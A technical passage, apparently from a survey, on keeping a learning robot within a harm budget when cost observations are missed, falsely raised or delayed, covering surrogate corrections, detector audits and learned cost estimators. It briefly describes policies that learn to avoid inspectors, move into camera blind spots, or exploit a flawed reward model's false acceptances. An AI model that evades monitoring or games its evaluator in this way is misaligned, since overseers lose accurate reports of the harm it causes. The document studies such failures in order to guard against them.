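Suppose 150 of the arm's 200 steps can be inspected, and these include 1.5 harmful steps on average. The other 50, at the back of the shelf, cannot be inspected and include 1.0 harmful steps on average. The true cost is 2.5, which exceeds the budget of 2, so λ should rise. The calculation below shows how the treatment of the missing costs affects the result.

| Treatment of the 50 missing costs | Cost used to update λ | Effect on λ |
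|---|---|---|
| Record zero | 1.5 | Falls |
| Ignore them and scale up the rest | 2.0 | Stays the same |
| Assume the worst case | 51.5 | Rises sharply |
| Estimate them with a model | 1.5 plus the estimate | Rises only if the estimate exceeds 0.5 |
| Inspect a random tenth and multiply by ten | 2.5 on average | Rises on average |

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested treating unobserved rewards as zero on a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant, but saw its reward only if it requested monitoring, which carried a penalty of 0.2 per step. Watering therefore seemed to earn a reward only when monitored, so the robot kept requesting monitoring throughout training.

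For costs, we should expect the opposite behaviour, because zero is the best possible cost. The arm would learn to avoid the inspector for the same reason it moved into the camera's blind spot.

More practice would not correct this. Learning algorithms often start with optimistic guesses and revise them when results are worse than expected. Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor with a small coin nearby, a large one far away, and a button that reveals the coins' rewards but carries a penalty. An optimistic agent keeps collecting the small coin without pressing the button, so it never sees a reward that could change its guess. Assuming that an unseen cost is zero is also optimistic, and the arm would have no evidence against it.

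Ignoring the missing steps avoids counting them as zero cost but can still give the wrong total. In the table, scaling up from the inspected steps assumes that the back of the shelf is as safe as the front, although the back is twice as dangerous per step. The cost critic also has no training data for the back, so its predictions there depend on how the network generalises.

### Assuming the worst and seeking observation

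Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, treat a reward that the learner has never seen as the lowest possible reward. They consider all the worlds that would produce the same observations and look for the policy that does best in the worst of them. In one test, on a grid with a treasure worth 1 and several cells with a hidden reward of −10, their agent learned to reach the treasure and avoid those cells. An earlier algorithm by Parisi and colleagues kept entering them because it started with random reward estimates that it could never correct. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the earlier algorithm would also have eventually learned to avoid them if it had started with pessimistic estimates.

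For costs, the worst case gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any result about rewards. A step can cost at most 1, so

true cost ≤ observed cost + expected number of unobserved steps

A policy that keeps the right-hand side within the budget is safe whatever the hidden costs are. However, an arm with an observed cost of 1.5 could average only half an unobserved step per episode. If the task requires 50 steps at the back of the shelf, no policy can keep the right-hand side within the budget, and λ grows without limit, as it does when false alarms use up the budget.

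A smaller fixed penalty may still be a poor compromise. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports more frequent violations with a constant of 5 in the cost estimate than with a constant of 3. This evidence is indirect because the test was of a correction for cost estimates that are too low, not for missing costs.

Pessimism also discourages the agent from exploring. If the arm assumes that every placement at the back breaks a glass, it never goes there to find out. Kazemipour and colleagues alternate between "observe" episodes, in which the agent earns a bonus for trying actions whose rewards it has not yet seen, and "optimise" episodes, in which it follows its cautious estimates. They prove a limit on how long the agent can perform noticeably worse than the best cautious policy. This limit grows with 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest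 non-zero chance of seeing a reward. In the treasure grid, the agent still learned the right policy when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, but it took much longer. Giving it a model of the monitor in advance cut the number of steps by 30% on average.

Trying to observe a cost can itself do harm, because the arm has to use a dangerous grip to observe its cost. If the inspector catches 5% of cracks, the arm will crack 20 glasses on average by the time one is recorded. The theorem doesn't limit the harm done during this period, so it makes sense to improve the inspection before exploring.

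Randomly inspecting the arm's normal work avoids deliberately testing dangerous grips. It gives the correct average in the table, but the estimate is noisier. If harmful steps occur independently, the standard error over ten episodes is about 1.1 harmful steps, compared with 0.5 for full inspection.

### Estimating what nobody saw

Mohammedalamen and Bowling also trained a neural network to predict the missing rewards from the observed ones. In one experiment, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of a room. It learned to water plants properly in both halves, although its data could not rule out that watering was harmful in the right half.

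The method failed when the unmonitored half contained cacti, which carried a penalty of 1 if watered. The robot's input distinguished cacti from other plants, but the robot watered them about as often. An arm that learned about breakages from tumblers at the front of the shelf could make the same mistake with wine glasses at the back.

To reduce such errors, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and different for unfamiliar ones. They repeatedly drew ten models at random and trained the policy on the worst one. The resulting policy watered the most affected type of unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as before and still watered ordinary plants. A version for costs could use the highest of several predicted costs, which would be less restrictive than assuming a cost of 1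 everywhere but would still fail if all the models made the same mistake.

When the rule for harm is known and only the state is hidden, a robot can use its belief b about the state to compute the expected cost C(b, a) of an action a. For example, if every fast reach into an occupied space breaks a glass, the robot can estimate the cost of a fast reach from the probability that the space is occupied, without an inspection. The estimate is right on average if both the rule and the belief are correct.

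### Costs that can never be learned

A learner can eventually learn a cost if there is some chance of observing it, the monitor is truthful, and the learner keeps trying the action. If that chance is zero, more episodes don't help. For example, if nobody ever inspects the back of the shelf and a crack there has no other visible effect, the record is the same whether placements there crack every glass or none, so the argument behind the no-free-lunch theorem applies.

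Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a monitored problem solvable if one policy is optimal in every world that fits the observations, and unsolvable if none is. They call it hopeless if every policy is optimal in some such world, as when the learner never sees any reward. A problem can be solvable even if some rewards stay hidden. The same would apply to hidden costs if, for example, a robot arm could fill the front of a shelf just as quickly without harm, because it would never need to know what happens at the back.

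If the arm does have to use the back, the missing information must come from outside its record. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) studies a learner that sees rewards but no costs, and uses demonstrations of the task to infer which states are safe. If skilled workers always grip wine glasses by the bowl, for example, the arm could treat other grips as suspect. But the workers may choose that grip because it is quicker, so their demonstrations alone wouldn't show whether other grips cause damage.

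## Correcting costs when the error rates can be estimated

If the operators know m and f, they can remove the average effect of misses and false alarms. The expected observed cost is linear in the number of harmful steps, so they can invert the formula and adjust either each recorded cost or the budget.

### A surrogate for each recorded cost

Let c̃ be the recorded cost of a step, which is 1 for an alarm and 0 for silence. The surrogate cost is

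ĉ = (c̃ − f) / (1 − f − m)

On a harmless step, c̃ averages f, so the surrogate averages 0. On a harmful step, c̃ averages 1 − m, so the surrogate averages 1. The surrogate's average therefore equals the true cost in both cases, although no individual value does.

With m = 0.4 and f = 0.01, the denominator is 0.59. An alarm counts as 0.99/0.59, or 1.68, and a silent step counts as −0.01/0.59, or −0.017. The extra 0.68 on each alarm makes up for harmful steps that the system missed, and the small credit for each silent step cancels the false alarms. The credit also removes the arm's incentive to end episodes early, because another harmless step no longer adds to the expected cost.

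The software has to keep the negative values. If it rounds them up to zero, harmless steps have an average cost of 0.017, which adds about 3.3 false costs per episode, more than the 2 that false alarms added before the correction.

The correction also makes the costs noisier. Dividing by 0.59 multiplies the variance of the recorded cost by 1/0.59², or about 2.9. For an arm with 2 independent harmful steps per episode, the standard error over ten episodes is about 0.95, compared with 0.45 for a perfect detector. Reducing the standard error to 0.45 would take about 45 episodes.

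### The same correction applied to the budget

The operators can instead leave the recorded costs alone and work out what an arm with exactly d harmful steps would record:

corrected budget = fT + (1 − f − m)d

For the arm, this is 2 + 0.59 × 2, or 3.18 observed events per episode. The surrogate total exceeds 2 exactly when the observed total exceeds 3.18, so both versions settle at the same true harm. They differ only in the scale of λ and its updates. If episodes vary in length, T has to be the actual number of steps in each episode.

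Both versions depend on accurate estimates of the error rates. If the true miss rate is 0.6 instead of the estimated 0.4, the arm settles where 2 + 0.39N = 3.18, which gives N = 3.0. It then causes 50% more harm than the operators agreed to, while the logged costs still meet the constraint.

As with uncorrected costs, errors in f matter far more than errors in m. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.005, the arm settles at 3.7 harmful steps. If it is 0.016, even a motionless arm records 3.2 events, which exceeds the corrected budget, so λ grows without limit. Near the assumed rates, an error of 0.1 percentage points in f moves the settling point about as far as an error of 10 percentage points in m.

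### As f + m approaches 1

The closer f + m is to 1, the less information an alarm gives about harm. Throughout the table, f is 0.01 and the true harm is 2 steps per episode.

| Miss rate m | 1 − f − m | Value of an alarm | Value of silence | Corrected budget | Standard error over ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.010 | 3.98 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 1.68 | −0.017 | 3.18 | 0.95 |
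| 0.8 | 0.19 | 5.2 | −0.053 | 2.38 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 11 | −0.11 | 2.18 | 5.2 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 99 | −1.0 | 2.02 | 45 |

At a miss rate of m = 0.9, the corrected budget is only 0.18 per episode above the cost recorded for a motionless arm, and ten episodes can't reliably distinguish 2 harmful steps per episode from 7. When the false-alarm rate f and the miss rate m add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. When they add up to more than 1, alarms are more likely on safe steps than on harmful ones. If the true sum is just over 1 but the estimate is just under it, the corrected cost therefore falls as harmful steps increase.

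*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same threshold for language models that learn from an unreliable checker. When 1 − f − m is zero or less, further training stalls or makes the model worse. When it is above zero, the noise mostly slows learning.

A force sensor with f = 0.01 would have to miss 99% of harmful steps to reach this threshold, but a visual detector can exceed it for one kind of failure. *CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robots on a drawer task with Robometer, a model that estimates progress from images. Its success test rejected 27% of real successes and accepted 89% of failures in which the robot handled the wrong object, so the two error rates add up to 1.16 for that kind of failure. *Robometer* (2026) reports a similar weakness in another model, RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score when a robot moved something other than the target bowl.

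### From noisy labels to imperfect verifiers

The correction comes from work on training classifiers with labels that are sometimes wrong. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), Natarajan and co-workers showed in 2013 that known error rates can be used to turn a loss computed on noisy labels into an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean ones.

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, applied this to rewards. They handled rewards with more than two values by inverting a matrix of error probabilities, and proved that Q-learning still converges to the optimal policy with the surrogate reward. For yes-or-no rewards, their bound on the amount of data needed grows with 1/(1 − f − m)².

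One test used CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a simulated cart and earns a reward of 1 for each step, up to 200. The noise changed some of these rewards to −1. At a noise level of 0.7, a deep Q-learning agent scored 17.2 with the noisy rewards, 185.8 with surrogate rewards based on the known error rates, and 189.3 with surrogates based on estimated rates. If 70% of the rewards flip, the average step earns −0.4, so the uncorrected agent earns more by letting the pole fall.

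The results on Atari games were less consistent. At a noise level of 0.3, correcting with estimated error rates raised scores by an average of 80.8% over five games, but the score in Seaquest fell from 408.7 to 262.4. Each result came from about three training runs.

Wang and colleagues estimated the rates by taking the most frequent reward for each state and action as the true one, then counting how often the others appeared. This requires the true reward to be fixed for each state and action, and the detector to be usually right. With a miss rate of 0.6, a majority vote would label every harmful action harmless. The arm would also have to repeat the same dangerous grip many times.

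In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on maths problems with an automatic answer checker. They call the surrogate formula a backward correction and compare it with a forward correction, which needs only m. The forward correction multiplies each policy update by m after a positive verdict and by m − 1 after a negative one. These weights average zero for truly correct answers and −(1 − f − m) for wrong ones. The expected update therefore points in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker, but is smaller.

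With artificial noise of f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, both corrections performed almost as well as training with a perfect checker. When Cai and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong rates, the forward method's performance barely changed. The backward method did well when the supplied rates underestimated the total noise and worse when they overestimated it.

Another experiment used a real rule-based checker that tends to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. A small language model rechecked some of the rejections, which gave a running estimate of m. The table shows average percentage scores over six maths benchmarks.

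| Model | Uncorrected checker | Rejections rechecked | Rechecks plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Simply overturning the wrong rejections lowered the score for three of the four models.

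We cannot judge from these results how well the correction would keep a robot within a budget. In episodes of fixed length, constant error rates shift and shrink every policy's expected reward in the same way, so the best policy stays the same. But a budget is a fixed number, so the same changes to expected cost alter which policies meet it. The tests with wrong rates are an especially poor guide, because underestimating m did little damage to maths scores but would put the arm over its budget.

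The forward correction also can't replace the surrogate in the multiplier update. Its weights add up to −(T − N)(1 − f − m) over an episode, so recovering N still requires f. Many training algorithms rescale rewards to a standard mean and spread, which cancels a constant correction. Cai and colleagues skip this rescaling. An arm whose algorithm standardises costs for the policy update would still need the correction in the multiplier update, which depends on the total cost.

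A short search of research preprints found no experiment that applies this correction to a cost budget or to a robot. In the nearest study, *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) trained software agents to operate desktop programs and used a vision-language model to judge success from the final screenshot. They set aside a third of their own tasks to measure the judge's error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux. Success rates averaged 5.1 percentage points higher with corrected rewards than with raw ones.

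### Auditing the detector

To estimate the rates for the arm, someone has to compare the detector's output with a more reliable check on a sample of steps. Over 100 episodes with 2 harmful steps each, m = 0.4 and f = 0.01 would produce about these counts:

| | Harmful steps | Harmless steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 120 | 198 |
| Silence | 80 | 19,602 |

Checking the 318 alarms would show that 198 were false. Because nearly all of the 20,000 steps are harmless, that count is enough to estimate f at about 1%. It can't be used to estimate m, because the same alarms could appear whether the system missed no harmful steps or hundreds. Estimating m requires checking the silent steps, where all the misses are, and only about one in 250 of those is harmful.

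One workable plan is to check every alarm and a random tenth of the silent steps, then count each miss found as ten. About 2,300 checks would find the 120 true alarms and around 8 misses, which gives a miss rate of m = 80/(120 + 80), or 0.4. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only about 8 misses, and the 95% interval for m runs from about 0.22 to 0.57.

The inspector can find more misses for the same effort by checking risky steps more often. For example, the sample could include half of the silent steps at the back of the shelf and one in fifty of the rest. Each miss found at the back would then count as 2 misses, and each miss found elsewhere as 50. Leaving out the low-risk steps altogether would hide any misses among them.

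The precision of m depends mainly on the number of harmful events in the audit. The next table assumes that the inspector identifies every harmful event and finds that the detector missed 40% of them. The last column shows where the arm could settle if the operators used m = 0.4 but the true rate were at either end of the interval.

| Harmful events | Missed | 95% interval for m | True harmful steps per episode |
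|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.12–0.74 | 1.4–4.7 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.19–0.64 | 1.5–3.4 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.26–0.55 | 1.6–2.7 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.30–0.50 | 1.7–2.4 |
| 400 | 160 | 0.35–0.45 | 1.8–2.2 |

The operators need about 100 harmful events before the uncertainty in m shifts the result by less than half a harmful step. At 2 events per episode, they would have to inspect 50 complete episodes. They could stage the events with cheap glasses, but the detector may recognise deliberate knocks more easily than accidental ones. If the detector missed none of 30 events, a miss rate of nearly 10% would still be plausible.

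Estimating the false-alarm rate f to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 harmless steps, or 190 episodes. The effort is modest because nothing has to break and the inspector checks only about 380 alarms. The arm should be doing its normal work during these steps, since a detector may raise fewer false alarms when the arm is still.

These sample sizes assume independent errors. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) injects independent errors into detectors of task success but cautions that a real detector's errors may be highly correlated from one state to the next. If every false alarm lasts five steps, the audit needs about five times as many episodes to reach the same precision.

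The inspector's mistakes also distort the audit. If the inspector works from the same camera images and overlooks half of the 80 missed cracks, the estimate of m falls to 40/160, or 0.25. The corrected budget is then 3.48 and the arm settles at 2.5 harmful steps. A physical check of the glass is better because it doesn't depend on the camera.

### Rates that vary and drift

A single correction can't fix errors that depend on where the arm works. In the earlier shelf example, dividing the observed costs of 3.6 at the front and 1.6 at the back by the same number still makes the back look safer. Correcting each region with its own miss rate, 10% at the front and 80% at the back, gives costs of 3.6/0.9 = 4 and 1.6/0.2 = 8, which match the true harm. But each region then needs its own audit, so five regions would take about 500 harmful events.

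Cai and colleagues tested noise that varied with an answer's format. Their checker rejected correct answers 5% of the time in some formats and 45% in others, and it accepted wrong answers 20% of the time. Without correction, training lowered the average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. This suggests that approximate error rates can still help a learner, although these maths models were trained without a constraint.

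Other experiments show that averages can hide important patterns of error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) gave a checker systematic errors on a simple task. Depending on the pattern of errors, learning slowed, plateaued or collapsed, and the overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a model trained against imperfect automatic tests stayed within a preset performance margin, but nearly half of its undeserved reward was for real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks.

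In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate both error rates for each sample when training the reward models that score a language model's answers. A neural network predicts the two rates from the sample, and the surrogate formula uses them to correct the sample's label. The network trains until the corrected labels match a small set of clean ones on similar samples. Pan and colleagues note that such rates generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone. Their theory also requires the two rates to add up to less than 1 everywhere, so the method would fail for a place the arm's camera never sees.

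The results of *CriticHack* suggest how an average rate can drift during training. All five initial training runs with Robometer raised both successes and wrong-object failures, while runs with the simulator's exact reward raised only successes. Robometer's success test accepts most wrong-object failures, so as they become a larger share of all failures, its average false-acceptance rate can rise. (Accepting a failure in a reward corresponds to missing a harmful step in a cost, since both make the policy look better than it is.)

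The arm's operators therefore need to keep auditing as the policy changes. Cai and colleagues use a moving average of recent rechecks. If the arm's inspector checks ten complete episodes a day, that gives about 20 harmful events a day, so a window of 100 events covers five days. The average event in the window is about two days old and may come from a policy that has since changed. A shorter window tracks the current policy more closely but gives a less precise estimate.

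### Correction or a safety margin

A simpler approach is to leave the costs uncorrected and lower the budget, which requires only an upper limit on the miss rate m. If m never exceeds 0.4, the earlier bound N ≤ d/(1 − M) shows that an observed budget of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 keeps the true harm at 2 or less.

The margin fails when there are many false alarms, because it can only tighten the budget, and the budget must be loosened to account for them. With f = 0.01, even a motionless arm records 2 events, which exceeds a budget of 1.2.

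The operators can combine the two by putting cautious rates into the corrected budget. An audit of 100 harmful events might give an upper limit of 0.50 for m, and a separate test might give a lower limit of 0.009 for f. The corrected budget is then 1.8 + 0.491 × 2, or 2.78. If the true rates are 0.4 and 0.01, the arm settles at 1.3 harmful steps, about a third below its allowance. More auditing would recover some of that difference. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) studies the related problem of a learner that has to estimate its own limits, and proves bounds on lost reward and violations when the learner uses cautious estimates.

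Margins in the literature often protect against errors other than missed costs. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) adds a margin to the cost estimate to cover chance variation in a finite sample. More episodes reduce that variation, but not a 40% miss rate. The paper's guarantee also assumes a known bound on the remaining mismatch between the estimate and the policy's cost.

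A margin based on the worst per-step error is rarely practical for yes-or-no costs. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the margin to exceed the largest per-step prediction error multiplied by the number of steps. For an arm task with 200 steps and a budget of 2, that error would have to be below 0.01, but a single missed breakage is an error of 1.

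### Certifying a training set from 200 labels

Recorded episodes can also be checked directly with a small set of labels, without estimating the detector's error rates. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) selects safe episodes from a fixed dataset and trains a policy to imitate them. From comparisons of short clips, a network learns to score how safe each state looks, and each episode's score is the average over its states. The method keeps the highest-scoring episodes and uses 200 randomly chosen labels to test whether the selection is safe enough. Each label records only whether an episode exceeded its budget.

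At most 25% of the selected episodes should be unsafe, and the chance of certifying a selection that fails this should be at most 10%. The first test covers the top 15% of episodes, which contains about 30 of the 200 labels. If slightly more than 25% of a large selection were unsafe, the chance of finding 4 or fewer unsafe episodes among 30 would be just under 10%, so the selection passes only if 4 or fewer are unsafe. The actual test uses the hypergeometric distribution, which is exact for sampling from a finite dataset without replacement. The method tests a larger selection after each pass, stops at the first failure, and returns the last selection that passed. If the first test fails, it issues no certificate and falls back on a conservative selection.

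Haroon and Fleming tested this on 15 simulated tasks. The method certified a selection on four, and the trained policies stayed within budget on 12, including tasks where it had used the uncertified fallback. Imitating only the episodes that were truly within budget also succeeded on 12, but this requires a label for every episode.

The certificate applies to the training data, not the policy. On the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, well below the 25% target, but the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming also tested finished policies directly, using a statistical bound on average cost to confirm that ten of the 15 were within budget in every training run.

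They can also predict how many labels a certificate will need. On one navigation task, 200 labels gave a 66% chance of certification, and a 90% chance would have taken at least 360. If too many of the highest-scoring episodes are unsafe, more labels do not help.

All these labels came from the benchmark's own cost function, so they had no errors. Haroon and Fleming chose this to test the method separately from labelling mistakes. They also report a control with label noise, in which the selection became less precise but never received a false certificate. The proof, however, assumes that the 200 labels are correct.

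On a real robot, missed harm would weaken the certificate. If the labeller overlooked 40% of unsafe episodes, a selection just above the 25% limit would appear to be only 15% unsafe. It would pass the first test about 52% of the time instead of 10%. The operators could compensate by testing against 15% instead of 25%, but the selection would then pass only if it had at most one unsafe label among the 30. They would also need a separate audit to estimate the labeller's miss rate.

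## Learning a cost estimator from sparse, late or unreliable labels

A few hundred labels can be enough to certify a dataset, but a policy in training needs a cost for every step. A cost estimator is a network that learns from labelled episodes to predict this cost from the robot's sensor data. It needs labels only during its own training, so labels that arrive in the evening can still help it produce prompt costs the next day. However, the multiplier and the cost critic now depend on the estimator's errors, which rarely have the constant rates that a correction by known m and f assumes.

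### Labels on segments

Labelling every step of one shelf-stacking episode would take 200 judgements. RLSF, the method introduced in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), reduces this number by showing an evaluator a whole episode, cutting it into segments and asking for one judgement per segment. A segment is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The method assumes that the budget is known and that each step has a true cost of 0 or 1.

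The estimator gives each step a probability of being safe. Multiplying these gives the probability that the whole segment is safe, so the obvious approach is to fit the product to the verdicts. This fails for long segments. If the network starts with 0.95 for each of 200 steps, the product is about 0.00003, and Chirra and colleagues found that the gradients quickly vanished or exploded. RLSF instead copies the verdict to every step in the segment and trains an ordinary classifier on single steps. With enough data, its output for a given step approaches

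p(safe) = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

where d_g and d_b measure how often that step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The cost is 1 if this probability is below one half and 0 otherwise, so in effect the segments vote on each step.

Many of the labels copied from segments to their steps are wrong, since an unsafe segment can consist mostly of harmless steps. But if the evaluator recognises every unsafe segment, the learned cost can be too high but not too low. A harmful step then never occurs in a segment labelled safe, so it always gets a cost of 1. A harmless step gets a cost of 1 only if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. A policy that meets the budget on learned cost therefore also meets it on true cost. The proof requires labelled examples of every step that the policy might take.

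The more common harm is, the shorter the segments must be. Suppose each of the arm's steps independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, which is the rate for an arm exactly on budget. For a harmless step in a segment of k steps, the other steps are all harmless with probability 0.99^(k−1), which stays above one half up to k = 69. In longer segments, most verdicts on ordinary motions are "unsafe", so the vote gives every step a cost of 1. With one verdict per episode, the arm's estimated cost would be 200. If the evaluator also raises false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the longest workable segment is 34 steps.

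Chirra and colleagues used one label per episode for tasks that limit the robot's position or speed. In Point Circle, a simulated robot drives around a circle and incurs a cost on each step outside two boundaries. After about 890 labelled episodes, RLSF's policy was out of bounds on 1.9% of steps and earned a return of 36.4. The best run of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard multiplier method trained on the exact costs, was out of bounds on 0.4% of steps and earned 45.3. SIM, which imitates good episodes and avoids bad ones, was out of bounds on 35% of steps, even with a label for every episode.

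Collisions with small obstacles are much briefer, so for those tasks Chirra and colleagues shortened the segments to single steps. In Point Goal, where the robot drives to a series of targets while avoiding obstacles, RLSF earned a reward of 24.7 at a cost of 35.1, against a budget of 40. The best run with exact costs earned 26.2 at a cost of 34.2. But the evaluator, a script that knew the true cost, had to judge about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or 7.9 million steps, which is more than a human inspector could judge.

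Voting also makes RLSF robust to some labelling errors. Suppose each unsafe segment contains one harmful step, and the evaluator misses 40% of unsafe segments at random. It still labels 60% of the segments containing a given harmful step as unsafe, so the vote gives that step the correct cost of 1. If the evaluator misses 60% instead, most of those segments are labelled safe and every harmful step gets a cost of 0.

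The vote can fail even with perfect labels if an action does harm only some of the time. If a firm grip cracks 30% of glasses and the state doesn't show which glasses will crack, most short segments with a firm grip are safe. The learned cost is then 0, although the expected cost is 0.3. RLSF's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed cost for each state and action.

To save labels, RLSF requests feedback only on episodes with enough states unlike those already labeled. In one comparison, about 1,950 labels chosen this way worked better than 2,000 chosen at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. Chirra and colleagues also point out that overestimates of cost tend to persist because the policy avoids those states, while underestimates lead the policy to visit states where new feedback corrects them. That correction depends on an evaluator who notices the harm and on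 a rule that still selects familiar states for feedback. Random inspections would therefore still be useful after the arm's motions no longer look new.

### One verdict per episode

An inspector may know only whether an episode went over budget. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, learn from this label alone, without knowing the cost of any step or the budget. Their method, TraCeS, trains a network that processes the episode step by step and estimates the probability P_t that it is still within budget after step t. This probability can never rise during an episode, because later steps cannot undo harm. Each step's safety score is the ratio P_t / P_(t−1). The product of these ratios is the probability for the whole episode, so a single label is enough to train them all.

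The step's cost is the negative natural logarithm of its score. Suppose P_t falls from 0.95 to 0.38 when the gripper closes at step 120. The step's score is 0.38/0.95 = 0.4, and its cost is 0.92. If P_t then stays at 0.38, all later steps have a cost of 0. A verdict that arrives at the end of the episode, or that evening, thus becomes a cost for a particular command.

These costs weight harmful steps differently. For the arm, the third harmful step takes the episode over its budget of 2, so it should carry most of the cost and the first two relatively little. In Low and Kumar's tests, the true budget was 25, and the learned cost typically peaked when the running total reached 25 or within the next five steps. The policy and the cost critic also receive the network's summary of the episode so far, which can indicate how much of the budget is left.

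Low and Kumar also use a different constraint, requiring 90% of episodes to be safe instead of limiting the average cost. If the arm's harmful steps are independent, an average of 2 per episode keeps only 68% of episodes to 2 or fewer, and the average has to fall to 1.1 to reach 90%. The multiplier enforces an even stricter version, which limits the average total of the learned costs per episode to −log 0.9, or 0.105. Ignoring discounting, an episode with a 1% estimated chance of being safe has a cost of 4.6, so at most about one episode in 44 can have an estimate that low.

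Low and Kumar compared TraCeS with RLSF, which is given the budget, and with PPO-Lagrangian, which is given both the costs and the budget. The table gives the average return, followed by the true cost, on four of the twelve tasks.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | RLSF | TraCeS | Episodes labelled (RLSF, TraCeS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 18.3, 23.5 | 14.3, 33.8 | 17.4, 11.3 | 7,479, 4,005 |
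| Hopper | 1,046, 29.1 | 1,578, 20.4 | 1,611, 17.1 | 6,690, 2,993 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008, 2.1 | 2,469, 0.5 | 2,373, 22.4 | 4,349, 2,749 |
| Walker2d | 2,682, 10.3 | 2,798, 0.3 | 2,211, 24.1 | 15,227, 5,735 |

TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all twelve tasks. On Walker2d, however, RLSF earned more reward with almost no violations, although it used nearly three times as many labels. A simpler version of Low and Kumar's method, which learned one cost per step and one budget, averaged a cost of 284 on Hopper. One difficulty is that the labels can't determine either the budget or the episodes' total costs, because adding the same amount to the budget and to every total leaves all the predicted verdicts unchanged.

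A script provided these verdicts, so they were always correct. Missed harm would change the budget that the network infers. If the arm's inspector misses 40% of harmful steps at random, an episode with 4 of them has a 52% chance of being judged within budget. Most verdicts would be negative only once an episode had at least 5 harmful steps, so the network would infer a limit of about 4 instead of 2. It has no other information about the budget with which to correct this error.

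### Comparisons between episodes

People can also judge which of two episodes was safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) combines these comparisons with a safe-or-unsafe label for each episode. The method starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which episode 1 is safer than episode 2 with probability σ(C₂ − C₁), where C₁ and C₂ are the episodes' learned costs and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training pushes the learned costs of safe episodes below 0 and those of unsafe episodes above 0. The policy must then keep the average learned cost at or below 0.

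A model can rank every episode correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose nine of the arm's episodes have 1 harmful step each and a tenth has 20, so the average is 2.9 and the arm is over budget. A model that scores the nine at −1 and the tenth at +3 orders them correctly and gives each the right sign, but the average score is −0.6, which meets the learned constraint. Li and colleagues argue that costs often have a long tail like this because one collision tends to lead to more.

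The PbCRL method adds a dead zone of width δ above zero. The training loss for an unsafe episode uses σ(C − δ) instead of σ(C), so training pushes the episode's estimated cost C higher. At C = 0, a dead zone of 1 raises the size of the gradient from 0.50 to 0.73. The table compares PbCRL with the standard Bradley–Terry model on two simulated navigation tasks.

| Task and budget | Cost model | Accuracy | Learned cost (limit 0) | True cost |
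|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | Bradley–Terry | 85% | 0.12 | 27.0 |
| Goal, 20 | PbCRL | 87% | 0.50 | 18.5 |
| Button, 40 | Bradley–Terry | 82% | −0.51 | 50.8 |
| Button, 40 | PbCRL | 80% | −0.12 | 37.5 |

On Button, only the policy trained with the more accurate cost model exceeded the true cost budget, by 27%. The model's estimate of that policy's cost was below the limit, so operators without access to the true cost would have seen nothing wrong.

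Li and colleagues also tested RLSF on Goal, where its return was only 5.8 and its learned cost was 89.5, compared with a true cost of 8.2. They attribute the overestimate to feedback on longer segments, which fits the earlier calculation for the arm. Chirra and colleagues got a return of 24.7 on a similar task, but they used a label for every step and twice the budget.

The dead zone has to be the right size, δ. On Goal, the true cost was 28.1 with no dead zone, 27.5 with δ = 0.1, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. The same δ applies to every unsafe episode, whether it contains 3 harmful steps or 20, so the best value depends on how bad the unsafe episodes are. Choosing δ by comparing true costs is possible in a simulator but not in a real kitchen, where the true cost isn't observed.

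PbCRL partly automates the choice. It uses 18,000 labelling queries before policy training and saves another 2,000 for later. It uses the later labels to adjust δ until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. An annotator who overlooked unsafe episodes would lower the labelled share, and the adjustment would then make the cost model less cautious.

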